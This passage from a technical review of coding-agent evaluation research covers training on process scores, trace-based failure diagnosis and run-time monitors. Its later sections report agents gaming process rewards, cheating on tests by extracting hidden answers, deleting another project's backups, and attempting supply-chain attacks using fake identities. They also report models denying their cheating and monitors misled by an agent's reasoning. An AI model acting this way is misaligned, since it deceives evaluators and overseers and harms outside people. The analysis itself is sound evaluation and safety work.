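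Sahoo and colleagues suggest choosing training runs by process score. They propose a test in which researchers train the same model on equally large sets of high-scoring and random passing runs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, carried out such a test with a different score, called TQS. It rewards agents for narrowing their search, for acting on their stated intentions and for changing approach after an error, among other patterns. Li and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,024 passing runs at a time and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

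| Training runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Lowest TQS | 21.8% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Highest TQS, same lengths as the random set | 27.0% |
| Highest TQS | 27.6% |
| Highest rated by GPT-4o | 28.4% |

The scores fall in the order expected if process quality matters, and the length-matched set suggests that shorter runs do not explain the gain. But Li and colleagues trained each model only once. Given the typical variation Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical evaluations, the difference between two models would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, before counting any variation from training. The 2.8-point gain over random runs could therefore be chance, though the 5.8-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is more convincing.

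Li and colleagues also asked five software-engineering students to compare successful runs of the same task without seeing their scores. The students agreed with TQS on 78.7% of the 724 pairs whose verdicts stayed the same when the presentation order was reversed. If the other 176 pairs count as disagreements, agreement drops to 63%. This is some evidence that a process score can reflect human judgement, but it does not validate AgentLens, which uses a different formula.

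*From Patches to Trajectories* goes further and constructs better runs. It uses the developers' fix to list the facts an agent would need to discover, then builds a run in short segments, at each step choosing the shortest candidate that makes enough progress. The student model never sees the fix. Training on these runs raised pass rates on SWE-bench Verified by 0.8 to 2.8 points over training on an equally large set of ordinary passing runs. The full set raised them by 7.2 to 10.8 points, but it also contained tasks that the teacher could not solve unaided, so better process explains only part of that gain.

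*ClawTrack* (2026) provides the closest evidence on repeatability, although it covers general tool-using agents. It compares training on 5,000 random correct runs with training on the 5,000 runs with the highest process scores. For a 14-billion-parameter model, pass^3 (success in all three attempts) was 30 with the high-scoring runs and 8 with the random ones. Training on higher-scoring runs may make a model more consistent, but this does not show that the low-scoring runs would fail if repeated.

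### Rewarding the process

Sahoo et al. and Oderinwale also propose using process scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, though neither trained a model this way. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks repeatedly and developers strengthen the behaviour that earns rewards. A process score could give partial credit to a sensible attempt that fails.

Training a model on the score is riskier than using it to select existing runs, because the model will learn whatever raises the score, while the teacher that produced those runs was not trained on it. Under ProcGrep's rule, an agent could receive the maximum of 0.70 without fixing the bug by reading two files, running any test, changing a comment, running the test again and submitting. It could also avoid the penalty for five edits in a row by reading a file after every fourth edit.

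AgentLens would be open to similar tricks. An agent could gain credit for verification by reopening an edited file, without running the code. Rewarding similarity to earlier solutions would also discourage an agent from finding better ones. Sahoo and colleagues warn that a high-scoring run may contain an incorrect or insecure patch.

Developers could reduce the risk by giving the process reward only when the patch passes hidden tests. They could also evaluate the trained agent on something the reward did not include, such as whether the tests it wrote fail on the original code and pass on the repaired version. An agent that had only learned to run tests after each edit would do badly on that measure.

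## Comparing failed and successful runs of the same task

Researchers also use traces to look for why runs fail. They usually start with a behavior that is more common in failed runs than in successful ones. One example is the search loop, a long stretch of searching and reading without an edit or a test. In Shu and colleagues' 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful runs contained one.

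Hard tasks may produce both the search loops and the failures, so these figures don't establish that the loops cause failure. The loops appeared in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks and 67.6% of runs on hard ones, and agents fail hard tasks more often. Mistaking a trace pattern for a cause of failure in this way is known as the difficulty confound.

### How much of the gap comes from difficulty

The published counts allow a rough estimate. The difficulty groups reflect how long human developers expected each repair to take.

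| Difficulty | Successful runs | Failed runs | Runs with a search loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (under 15 minutes) | 821 | 149 | 34.2% |
| Medium (15 to 60 minutes) | 905 | 400 | 49.5% |
| Hard (over an hour) | 89 | 136 | 67.6% |

Suppose that the chance of a search loop depended only on the difficulty group, and not on whether the run failed. The expected shares would then be

Failed runs: (149 × 34.2 + 400 × 49.5 + 136 × 67.6) / 685 = 49.8%

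Successful runs: (821 × 34.2 + 905 × 49.5 + 89 × 67.6) / 1,815 = 43.5%

Difficulty alone would therefore produce about 6 points of the 15-point gap that Shu and colleagues observed. They do not publish this calculation. It slightly overstates the role of difficulty if failed runs have more loops than successful ones within each group, because most runs on hard tasks failed. If failure adds the same number of points in every group, difficulty accounts for about 5.5 points and failure for 9.5.

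The true share could be much larger because the difficulty groups are so coarse. The medium group contains more than half of all runs, and its failures are probably concentrated on its harder tasks. Human estimates can also be a poor guide to what agents find hard. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) lists 12 tasks with short fixes that none of its 19 agents solved. Developers had estimated that four of these would take less than 15 minutes.

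### Describing, predicting and explaining a failure

Researchers can describe how failed runs differ from successful ones by counting how often a pattern appears in finished runs of each kind. The pattern helps predict failure only if it appears early enough to be useful and improves on a forecast that already accounts for the task and the agent. To explain a failure, researchers need evidence that the run would have passed if the agent had acted differently. The most direct way to get that evidence is to change the behaviour and run the agent again.

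Search loops predict failure only weakly, even in finished runs. In the counts above, about 34% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 22% of runs without one. A monitor that stopped every run with a loop would stop almost two successful runs for each failed one.

### TraceProbe's rules

TraceProbe searches for named patterns with fixed rules that use its action types. Three of the rules are:

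- A search loop is at least 10 consecutive searches or file reads, with no file change and no test or other validation command between them.
- Repeated reading means that the agent reads the same file at least three times within 10 actions without changing it in between.
- A run ends without a formal test if there is no recognised validation command that comes both after the last change to the source code and within the final five actions.

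The last rule can flag a careful agent. If an agent tests its repair and then spends five more actions inspecting its changes, TraceProbe records that it ended without a formal test.

Shu and colleagues applied the same rules to 1,330 runs on 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro to see whether the patterns hold on harder tasks. For each pattern, they report a value that matches an odds ratio. A value below 1 means that the pattern is more common in failed runs. For search loops on SWE-bench Verified, the odds are 0.411/0.589, or 0.70, in successful runs and 0.561/0.439, or 1.28, in failed ones, which gives a ratio of 0.55.

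| Pattern | Failed runs, Verified | Successful runs, Verified | Ratio, Verified | Ratio, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 56.1% | 41.1% | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Repeated reading | 44.7% | 34.0% | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Many edits without a structured plan | 13.3% | 9.1% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Repeated cycles of reading and failed or reverted edits | 8.8% | 5.0% | 0.55 | 1.34 |
| Claim of success without a passing test | 9.5% | 7.6% | 0.78 | 1.11 |
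| Same search repeated | 11.4% | 9.6% | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| Shell used despite a dedicated search or read tool | 14.9% | 15.0% | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| No formal test at the end | 58.2% | 63.2% | 1.23 | 0.85 |

Search loops were still linked to failure on Pro, but five of the eight patterns changed direction between Verified and Pro. For example, ending without a formal test was more common in successful runs on Verified but in failed runs on Pro, so a developer who relied on the Verified result would misjudge missing final tests on Pro. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since cycles of failed edits appeared in only 4.8% of the Pro runs, or about 64. The search-loop result on Pro may still reflect task difficulty, because the ratio pools all tasks.

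A pattern can also come from the harness. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Code and OpenCode had similar pass rates with Opus 4.6, but 49.6% of Claude Code's runs had many edits without a structured plan, compared with 0.4% of OpenCode's. If researchers pool runs from agents with different patterns and pass rates, a harmless pattern that is more common in the weaker agent's runs will look like a sign of failure.

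### Aligning a failed run with a successful one

Comparing runs of the same task controls for task difficulty. TraceProbe aligns a failed run with a successful one by finding their longest common subsequence, the longest series of actions that appears in both in the same order. Two actions match if they have compatible types, targets and effects.

In this invented example, the agents are again repairing `parse_duration`:

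- Successful run: search for `parse_duration`, read `durations.py`, edit `durations.py`, run the tests
- Failed run: search for `parse_duration`, read `durations.py`, read `cli.py`, edit `cli.py`, edit `cli.py` again, run the tests.

The search, the read of `durations.py` and the test run match. The three actions on `cli.py` form a divergence, which TraceProbe classifies by type. Work on different files counts as a difference in file selection. If the agent's later edit overwrites the earlier one, the overwrite also counts against edit stability. A separate category, completion behaviour, covers dead ends and inefficient ordering.

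A failed run nearly always differs from a successful one somewhere, so it helps to compare these differences with how often runs differ in general. The table compares two harnesses running the same model. The "one failed" columns cover tasks that only one of the two agents solved, and the "general" columns come from the broader comparison of the same two harnesses.

| Type of divergence | Opus 4.6, one failed | Opus 4.6, general | GPT-5.4, one failed | GPT-5.4, general |
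|---|---|---|---|---|
| File selection | 38.5% | 18.6% | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Edit stability | 15.4% | 13.2% | 37.6% | 31.4% |
| Completion behaviour | 38.5% | 13.6% | 57.4% | 47.0% |

With GPT-5.4, differences in files were nearly as common in general as when one agent failed, so they give almost no information about failure. With Opus 4.6, differences in files and in completion were two to three times as common when one agent failed as in general, but this result comes from only 52 tasks.

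Shu and colleagues also checked which functions the agents worked on. When the failed run turned to different functions from the successful one, it typically did so about 20 steps before it ended. This divergence can't be used as a warning while an agent is working on a new problem, because finding it requires a successful run of the same task. Two correct repairs may also change different functions, so the divergence shows a reviewer where to look but does not identify the mistake.

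### Long runs and early edits

Whether failed runs are longer or shorter than successful ones can depend on what researchers hold constant. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents that attempted the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. They then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that only some agents solved. In this comparison, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs.

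Both results can be true. Agents take more steps on hard tasks and fail them more often, so each agent's failed runs tend to be longer than its successful ones. But stronger agents may also take more steps on any given task. If a strong agent usually takes 60 steps and a weak one takes 30, the successful run will be longer on tasks that only the strong agent solves. Comparing runs within a task removes differences in difficulty but introduces differences between agents. Removing both would require comparing repeated runs by one agent on one task, and Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent on each task.

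They argue that the structure of a run is a better guide to success than its length. Agents that made their first edit later tended to have higher pass rates (a correlation of 0.68), while agents that spent more of their first 10 steps editing tended to have lower pass rates (−0.78). Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation also tended to have higher pass rates (0.50), but one agent, Trae with a Doubao model, solved 78% of the tasks with almost no validation.

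These correlations have only 19 data points, one per agent, and the early editors include old models such as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4. Those models may edit early and also fail for other reasons. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could flag runs that start with edits, but they also found that agents keep the same opening strategy however large the repair is. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately at every patch size, so the monitor would flag its successful runs as well as its failures, which would identify it as a weak agent but add nothing to its pass rate.

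They also conclude that the choice of model matters more than the harness. Two agents that used Opus 4.5 in different harnesses had the same outcome on 93% of tasks, and their pass rates differed by 0.9 points. This doesn't hold for every recent model, since Shu and colleagues measured a 14-point gap for GPT-5.4 between Codex and OpenCode.

### Failures in the right place

*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repairs fail because the agent never finds the faulty code, using 16,758 runs by seven models in three harnesses. It compared each failed run with the developers' fix and assigned the run to the earliest stage where it fell short. For example, a run fails at the file stage if the agent opened fewer than half of the files that the developers changed. The table shows the results for failed runs in SWE-agent. PolyBench Verified is a set of 382 tasks in four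 programming languages.

| Where the run fell short | GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5, PolyBench Verified | Qwen3-8B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened too few of the right files | 6.7% | 18.8% | 41.1% |
| Read too few of the right functions | 4.3% | 41.3% | 11.1% |
| Edited too few of the right functions | 20.9% | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Edited them, but the patch was wrong | 68.1% | 31.2% | 45.5% |

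On SWE-bench Verified, the five stronger models edited the right functions (at least half of those in the developers' fix) in 60–69% of their failures, in both SWE-agent and OpenHands. Some of these agents may therefore have missed part of the repair. On PolyBench, the share was only 21–33% for the same five models in SWE-agent, so the finding depends on the benchmark.

Data from Shu and colleagues show a similar pattern on SWE-bench Verified. OpenCode with GPT-5.4 changed every file in the developers' fix on 82.2% of tasks but passed only 64.2%, so it must have edited all the right files on at least half of the tasks it failed.

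Every agent failed the same 12 short tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute 10 of these failures to poor judgement about where in the program a fix belongs. In one of these tasks, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution each time a user saves and reloads it on certain high-resolution screens. The developers changed three lines so that the program saves the original resolution. The best agent found the correct file and understood the doubling, but tried to prevent it by changing four files that control the display. The diagnosis is plausible but untested, because Mehtiyev and Assunção reached it by reading the traces and comparing patches.

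### Repeated edits

An agent that keeps editing the same code may be guessing. Oderinwale's scoring rule deducts points for five edits in a row, but she set that penalty by hand. There is less evidence that edit streaks signal failure than the rule suggests.

Kim and colleagues classified 914 failures in which the agent had edited the right functions. In 29.1% of them, the agent tried at least three times to edit a file that the developers' fix changed, but none of those edits survived in the final patch. They call this "confused thrashing". In another 10.6%, the agent made an edit that resembled the developers' fix, then overwrote or damaged that edit. These two groups make up "coherence collapse", the largest category in their classification.

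"Confused thrashing" cannot serve as an early warning, because a reviewer can't apply the label without knowing which edits survived. It also can't be compared fairly between failed and successful runs, since a successful agent almost always leaves some edit in the right file. The label was more common in longer runs, so difficulty may partly explain this pattern too. How often agents overwrote nearly correct edits was unrelated to run length.

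Other measures of repeated editing give mixed results. On SWE-bench Verified, cycles of reading and failed or reverted edits were more common in failed runs, but on SWE-bench Pro they were more common in successful ones. When Oderinwale predicted outcomes from similar runs, matching runs by their edits gave an F1 of 0.256, barely better than picking runs at random.

What happens between edits may matter more than the number of edits. Mehtiyev and Assunção label each edit with its result, which separates clean changes from those that cause syntax errors. On one Django task, GPT-4 produced 28 syntax errors in 36 actions and never ran the project's tests. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions in the same harness, made one edit to the source code and passed. On an Astropy task, Kimi K2 and GPT-4 each took 32 steps and got into a cycle of edits and errors. Kimi K2, which had explored the code first,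 got out of the cycle and passed, but GPT-4 did not. A rule that counts only consecutive edits would miss these differences.

### When a failure begins

Coherence collapse happens late, after the agent has reached the right code. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, found that most failures begin early. They studied 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests general work on the command line. The runs came from seven models in three harnesses. For each failed run, annotators marked three points:

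| Point in the run | Median step |
|---|---|
| The error that decided the outcome | 7 |
| The point after which the agent never recovered | 12 |
| The first visible sign of the error | 16 |

The median failed run had 27 steps, so the agent typically went wrong in the first quarter of the run. In one example, GPT-5 tried to enter a project folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and GPT-5 built a whole website in the wrong folder. The mistake became visible only at step 23, when Git reported that there was no repository.

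Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of the decisive errors to misuse of available information, such as acting on an unchecked assumption or ignoring a stated requirement. They attribute another 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or skill, and most of the rest to obstacles in the environment. This suggests that many agents could have solved the task if they had checked more carefully. But the annotators knew how each run ended, and knowing that an assumption was wrong makes it look more careless.

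The annotators agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94 for the three points. But they worked from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have led them towards the same answers. In a related study, two annotators labelled 102 failed repairs without such a draft, and their kappa for the decisive step was 0.78.

*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) treats an error as decisive if replacing that step, while keeping everything before it, could have led to success. The diagnosis is the earliest such step. Taken literally, this would often be step 1, because the replacement could contain the whole repair. The annotators therefore counted a step as an error only if the agent had settled on a wrong direction, and not if it was still exploring several ideas. Deciding when an agent has settled takes judgement, so two careful reviewers may choose different steps.

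The early errors in Terminal-Bench and the late ones in SWE-bench may be compatible, because the benchmarks contain different kinds of tasks and the studies define the start of a failure differently. An agent may also misunderstand the bug at step 7, edit the right function at step 20 and still write the wrong repair as a result. Kim and colleagues would count this as a run that failed despite editing the right place, while Zhao and colleagues would place the start of the failure at step 7.

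Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. They also report that 92% of successful runs responded to an error signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs. This comparison favours successful runs because recovery never becomes impossible in them, so the agent has the whole run to respond. In the typical failed run, recovery became impossible at step 12, before the first visible sign of an error at step 16.

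### Warning signs during a run

All these diagnoses use the whole trace. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could detect failure while a run was still in progress. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening parts of 300 failed and 300 successful runs, without the outcomes, and asked whether each run had already passed the point of no recovery.

When the monitor raised an alarm, it was right 82% of the time. But when given only the task name, it caught just 18.2% of the runs that were past recovery. Adding the requirements raised that to 28.8%. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before they became unrecoverable. Half the runs in this sample failed, and the precision would probably be lower for an agent that fails less often.

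The requirements helped most with errors that looked normal by themselves. The share of ignored requirements that the monitor caught rose from 3% to 22%. For obstacles in the environment, such as a missing program, the share rose only from 38% to 42%, because these show in the agent's behaviour. A monitor that reads only action types would miss most ignored requirements, since an agent that ignores one may search, edit and test as usual.

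*Coherence Collapse* concerns lost progress in the code, while *Strained Coherence* (2026) proposes a warning sign in the agent's reasoning. The agent mentions a conflict, for example between a test result and its plan, then acts as if it had resolved it without gathering more information, arguing for one side or changing the plan. A reviewer can recognise this pattern without knowing the correct repair, which is an advantage over methods that need the developers' fix. But the reviewer needs the model's full reasoning, and some harnesses provide only a summary.

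An automated diagnosis after the run can use more information, including the errors from the failed tests. TrajAudit uses these errors to guess where the mistake lies, hides most of the irrelevant tool output and lets a model open the hidden parts when needed. Across 102 runs, it found the step annotated as the mistake in 11 more runs than the best existing method when the developers' fix was available (10.8 percentage points) and in 22 more when it wasn't (21.6 points). Wang and colleagues kept only failures with exactly one failing test, so the results may not carry over to runs that went wrong in several ways.

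### Changing the suspect step

If a step caused a failure, correcting it should let the agent succeed. Wang and colleagues tested this on 30 of their failed runs, chosen at random. The annotators kept everything before the suspect step, replaced that step with a corrected plan or edit without consulting the developers' fix, and let the agent continue. All 30 runs then succeeded.

This is much stronger evidence than a correlation. The result is unlikely to be luck, because even if half of such runs would have passed on a simple retry, the chance of 30 successes would be about one in a billion. But the replacement also gave the agent human help, and in some cases the corrected step may have contained most of the fix. The same help might have worked as well five steps later. Wang and colleagues would need to offer similar help at other steps to show that the chosen step mattered more, and they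 describe no such control. They acknowledge that the result does not prove the step was the only cause.

Kim and colleagues tested two remedies for coherence collapse. They first took the five failed runs in which the agent had written exactly the developers' fix and later destroyed it, and submitted the earlier version instead. All five passed. This was almost certain in advance, because the developers' fix passes the tests by design. The result confirms that the agents lost a correct repair, but a harness that saved good versions automatically would have to identify them without access to the developers' fix.

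The other remedy was tested in a full experiment with GPT-5 on 500 tasks. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that at least three of six other models had also opened for that task, the harness flagged the file as relevant. The pass rate rose from 66.0% to 69.0%, with 39 tasks gained and 24 lost (p = 0.08). This gain could be due to chance. Given the typical variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, reliably detecting a three-point difference would take about four complete runs of the benchmark with each version.

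Even a clear gain would not have confirmed the diagnosis that GPT-5 usually found the right code but failed to repair it, because the messages helped it identify the relevant files. A more direct test would leave the file information unchanged, protect edits that had passed the agent's own tests, and check whether fewer runs ended with a damaged repair.

Shu and colleagues leave such experiments to future work, so nobody can tell from their data whether search loops cause any failures. To find out, a harness could detect a loop after the tenth search or read and randomly choose whether to interrupt it with a message. The message should contain no hint about the task, since a hint might itself raise the pass rate. If the interrupted runs passed more often than the others, the loops would be causing some failures. Equal pass rates would probably mean that loops are a symptom of hard tasks,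 and a lower pass rate among the interrupted runs would mean that the agent needed the extra reading.

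## Reviewing evaluation transcripts for cheating and unauthorised actions

A failed run lowers the pass rate, which gives researchers a reason to open its trace. A passing run gives them no such reason, even if the agent broke the rules to pass. In these invented runs, three agents repair `parse_duration`, which crashes on an empty text, and all three patches pass the tests:

- Agent A edits the wrong file twice, repeats a failed command and then finds the right line almost by accident. AgentLens might call this a Lucky Pass, but the agent broke no rule.
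- Agent B opens the scoring files, which the task forbids, and makes the function return the expected answers. The function still crashes on other texts, so the agent passed by cheating.
- Agent C writes a correct repair. The disk is full when it tries to run the tests, so it deletes a folder of backups that belongs to another project. It solved the task honestly but took an unauthorised action on the way.

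An evaluator should not count agent B's pass, because it is not evidence that the agent can repair code. Agent C's pass is good evidence of skill, and the deleted backups are a separate finding about safety. If the evaluator recorded C's run as a failure, the score would understate the agent's ability, and readers would not learn about the deletion from it. A single act can be both cheating and an unauthorised action, for example when an agent breaks into another computer to steal the answers.

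### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, but found so much cheating that it could not settle on a score. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and the result depended on how it scored those attempts:

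| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

A hypothetical example shows how the same runs can produce such different figures. A model attempts ten tasks of each length, and every attempt in which it cheats passes the tests.

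| Length of task | Honest passes | Cheating attempts | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 64 hours | 1 | 8 | 1 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 70% on 4-hour tasks to 40% on 16-hour tasks, crossing 50% at about 10 hours. If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, the horizon is 64 hours, but that estimate rests on only two runs at that length, one of which succeeded. If cheating counts as success, the model passes at least 80% of the tasks at every length, and its horizon is beyond the longest task.

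METR had similar trouble with its real data. Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. Counting the attempts as successes put the estimate well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

The two lower estimates also depend on assumptions about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the attempts as failures assumes it would have failed every time, which underestimates its ability if it sometimes cheated on tasks it could solve. Discarding them assumes it would have done as well as on tasks of similar length it attempted honestly, which overestimates its ability if it cheated mainly when it was stuck. Its ability without cheating may therefore lie between 11.3 and 71 hours, but the confidence intervals are too wide to say much more.

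Any successful cheating that METR missed also raises both estimates, because it counts as an honest pass. METR had access to the model's full reasoning but does not explain in its post how reviewers searched for cheating or how much they probably missed. It does note that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

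### Rule search, model reader and human check

Evaluators often have far more transcripts than people can read, so they filter them in stages. A rule-based search first selects transcripts that contain fixed patterns, such as a web address. A language model then reads those transcripts, and people check the ones it flags.

After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) selected by this search. The search and review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

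A case missed at any stage never reaches the next. Anthropic's first search, which relied on an AI agent, covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and one of them turned out to be the fourth incident.

The larger search found all four known incidents, but this is weak evidence that it misses few incidents. A search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. Unknown incidents may also be harder to find than known ones.

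### How often model readers are wrong

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has used a model reader to look for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. In these tasks, an agent must attack a simulated system, within set limits, to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the reader labels both whole runs and individual actions. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had already identified to estimate how much it misses. The post does not give that estimate, but AISI treats the results as lower bounds on the amount of cheating.

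The Decoder reports these rates from AISI's chart:

| Model | Runs with a detected cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The rate for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 17.5%. The rates for the other two GPT models fall inside that interval, so the order of the three may be due to chance. Missed cases could affect the rates as much as chance does. If the reader caught 80% of the cheating and raised no false alarms, the true rate for GPT-5.6 Sol would be 12.6/0.8, or 15.8%. The ranking could also be wrong if the reader recognises cheating by one developer's models more easily than cheating by another's.

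Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative to reviewing the transcript. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

The agent's reasoning can mislead the reader. When Anthropic tested its monitors on past incidents, those that relied on the model's reasoning missed the most serious one. In that run, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitors to treat its actions as causing no real harm. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in its first report by relying on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It later judged that their reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated.

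Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from that run, one at a time and without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognise a real system. This suggests that a model reviewing a transcript might do better if it first judged the actions and results without seeing the agent's reasoning.

As with LIDAR's alarms, most of a reader's flags will be wrong if the act is rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 runs contain an unauthorised act, and the reader catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. People would have to check about 1,009 transcripts to confirm nine cases. AISI has released a tool called Transect that helps evaluators decide what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript.

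### Tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating

Evaluators can avoid much of this reading by setting a task that an agent can't pass without violating the instructions. Suppose the instructions say that `parse_duration` must return zero for an empty string, but one of the tests expects 60. An agent that follows the instructions will fail that test, so a pass is evidence that the agent violated them. The coding benchmark ImpossibleBench uses such tasks, and LIDAR's RESOLVE task contains a similar conflict. The instructions must state that they take priority over the tests, because otherwise an agent could reasonably follow the test.

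Using impossible tasks to measure cheating misses agents that try to cheat and fail. It may also provoke cheating that would be less common on ordinary tasks. In one evaluation that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model tried so persistently to reach AISI's evaluation systems that it triggered a security alert. The rate of cheating on impossible tasks is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on ordinary ones.

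Impossible tasks are more useful for comparing models under the same pressure. Anthropic built a cybersecurity exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But in Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world.

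### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that agents try to break into. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access so that they could download tools. The developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity, were switched off. AISI notes that these conditions differ from those under which the models are available to the public.

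AISI reviewed the transcripts of all 122 runs only after its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. The review consisted of an automated scan followed by expert reading. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports a total of 212,840 messages, or about 1,745 per run.

The review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions, but Chaos Labs points out that some of the agents' code ran outside the range, including on systems built to handle untrusted code.

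OpenAI says the agents' prompt identified the networks they were allowed to attack and named several systems as out of scope. But AISI acknowledges that it did not specifically tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the open internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the permitted scope. These faults may have made the behaviour more common, but they do not fully explain it, because some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

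### The arithmetic of rare acts

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be 4.5% to 14.4%. This average mixes very different models. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the remaining nine runs must involve Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% limits |
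|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | At most about 7% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall rate describes none of these models well. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the others less, the rate would probably have been higher, even if every model had behaved the same.

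The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity. The nine Mythos 5 runs therefore provide less evidence than nine unrelated cases would, and the true uncertainty is greater than the table's limits show.

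A clean result also leaves room for a substantial rate. If an act occurs in a share r of runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

r ≈ 3 / n

If an unauthorised action never occurs in 122 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/122, or 2.5%. At that rate, an agent would take the action about 250 times in 10,000 runs. Evaluators would need about 3,000 runs without the action to lower the limit to one in 1,000.

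This calculation assumes that reviewers notice every event. If they catch only half, the limit for 122 clean runs doubles to about 5%. A model may also get better at hiding what it does. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

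### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

Evaluators can study a rare act more efficiently by recreating the conditions in which it occurred. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports completed attacks in 29.2% of Astra's runs, 6.3% of Sol's and zero of GPT-5.5's. AISI tested Astra before its public release, with the cyber classifiers switched off and without using live systems.

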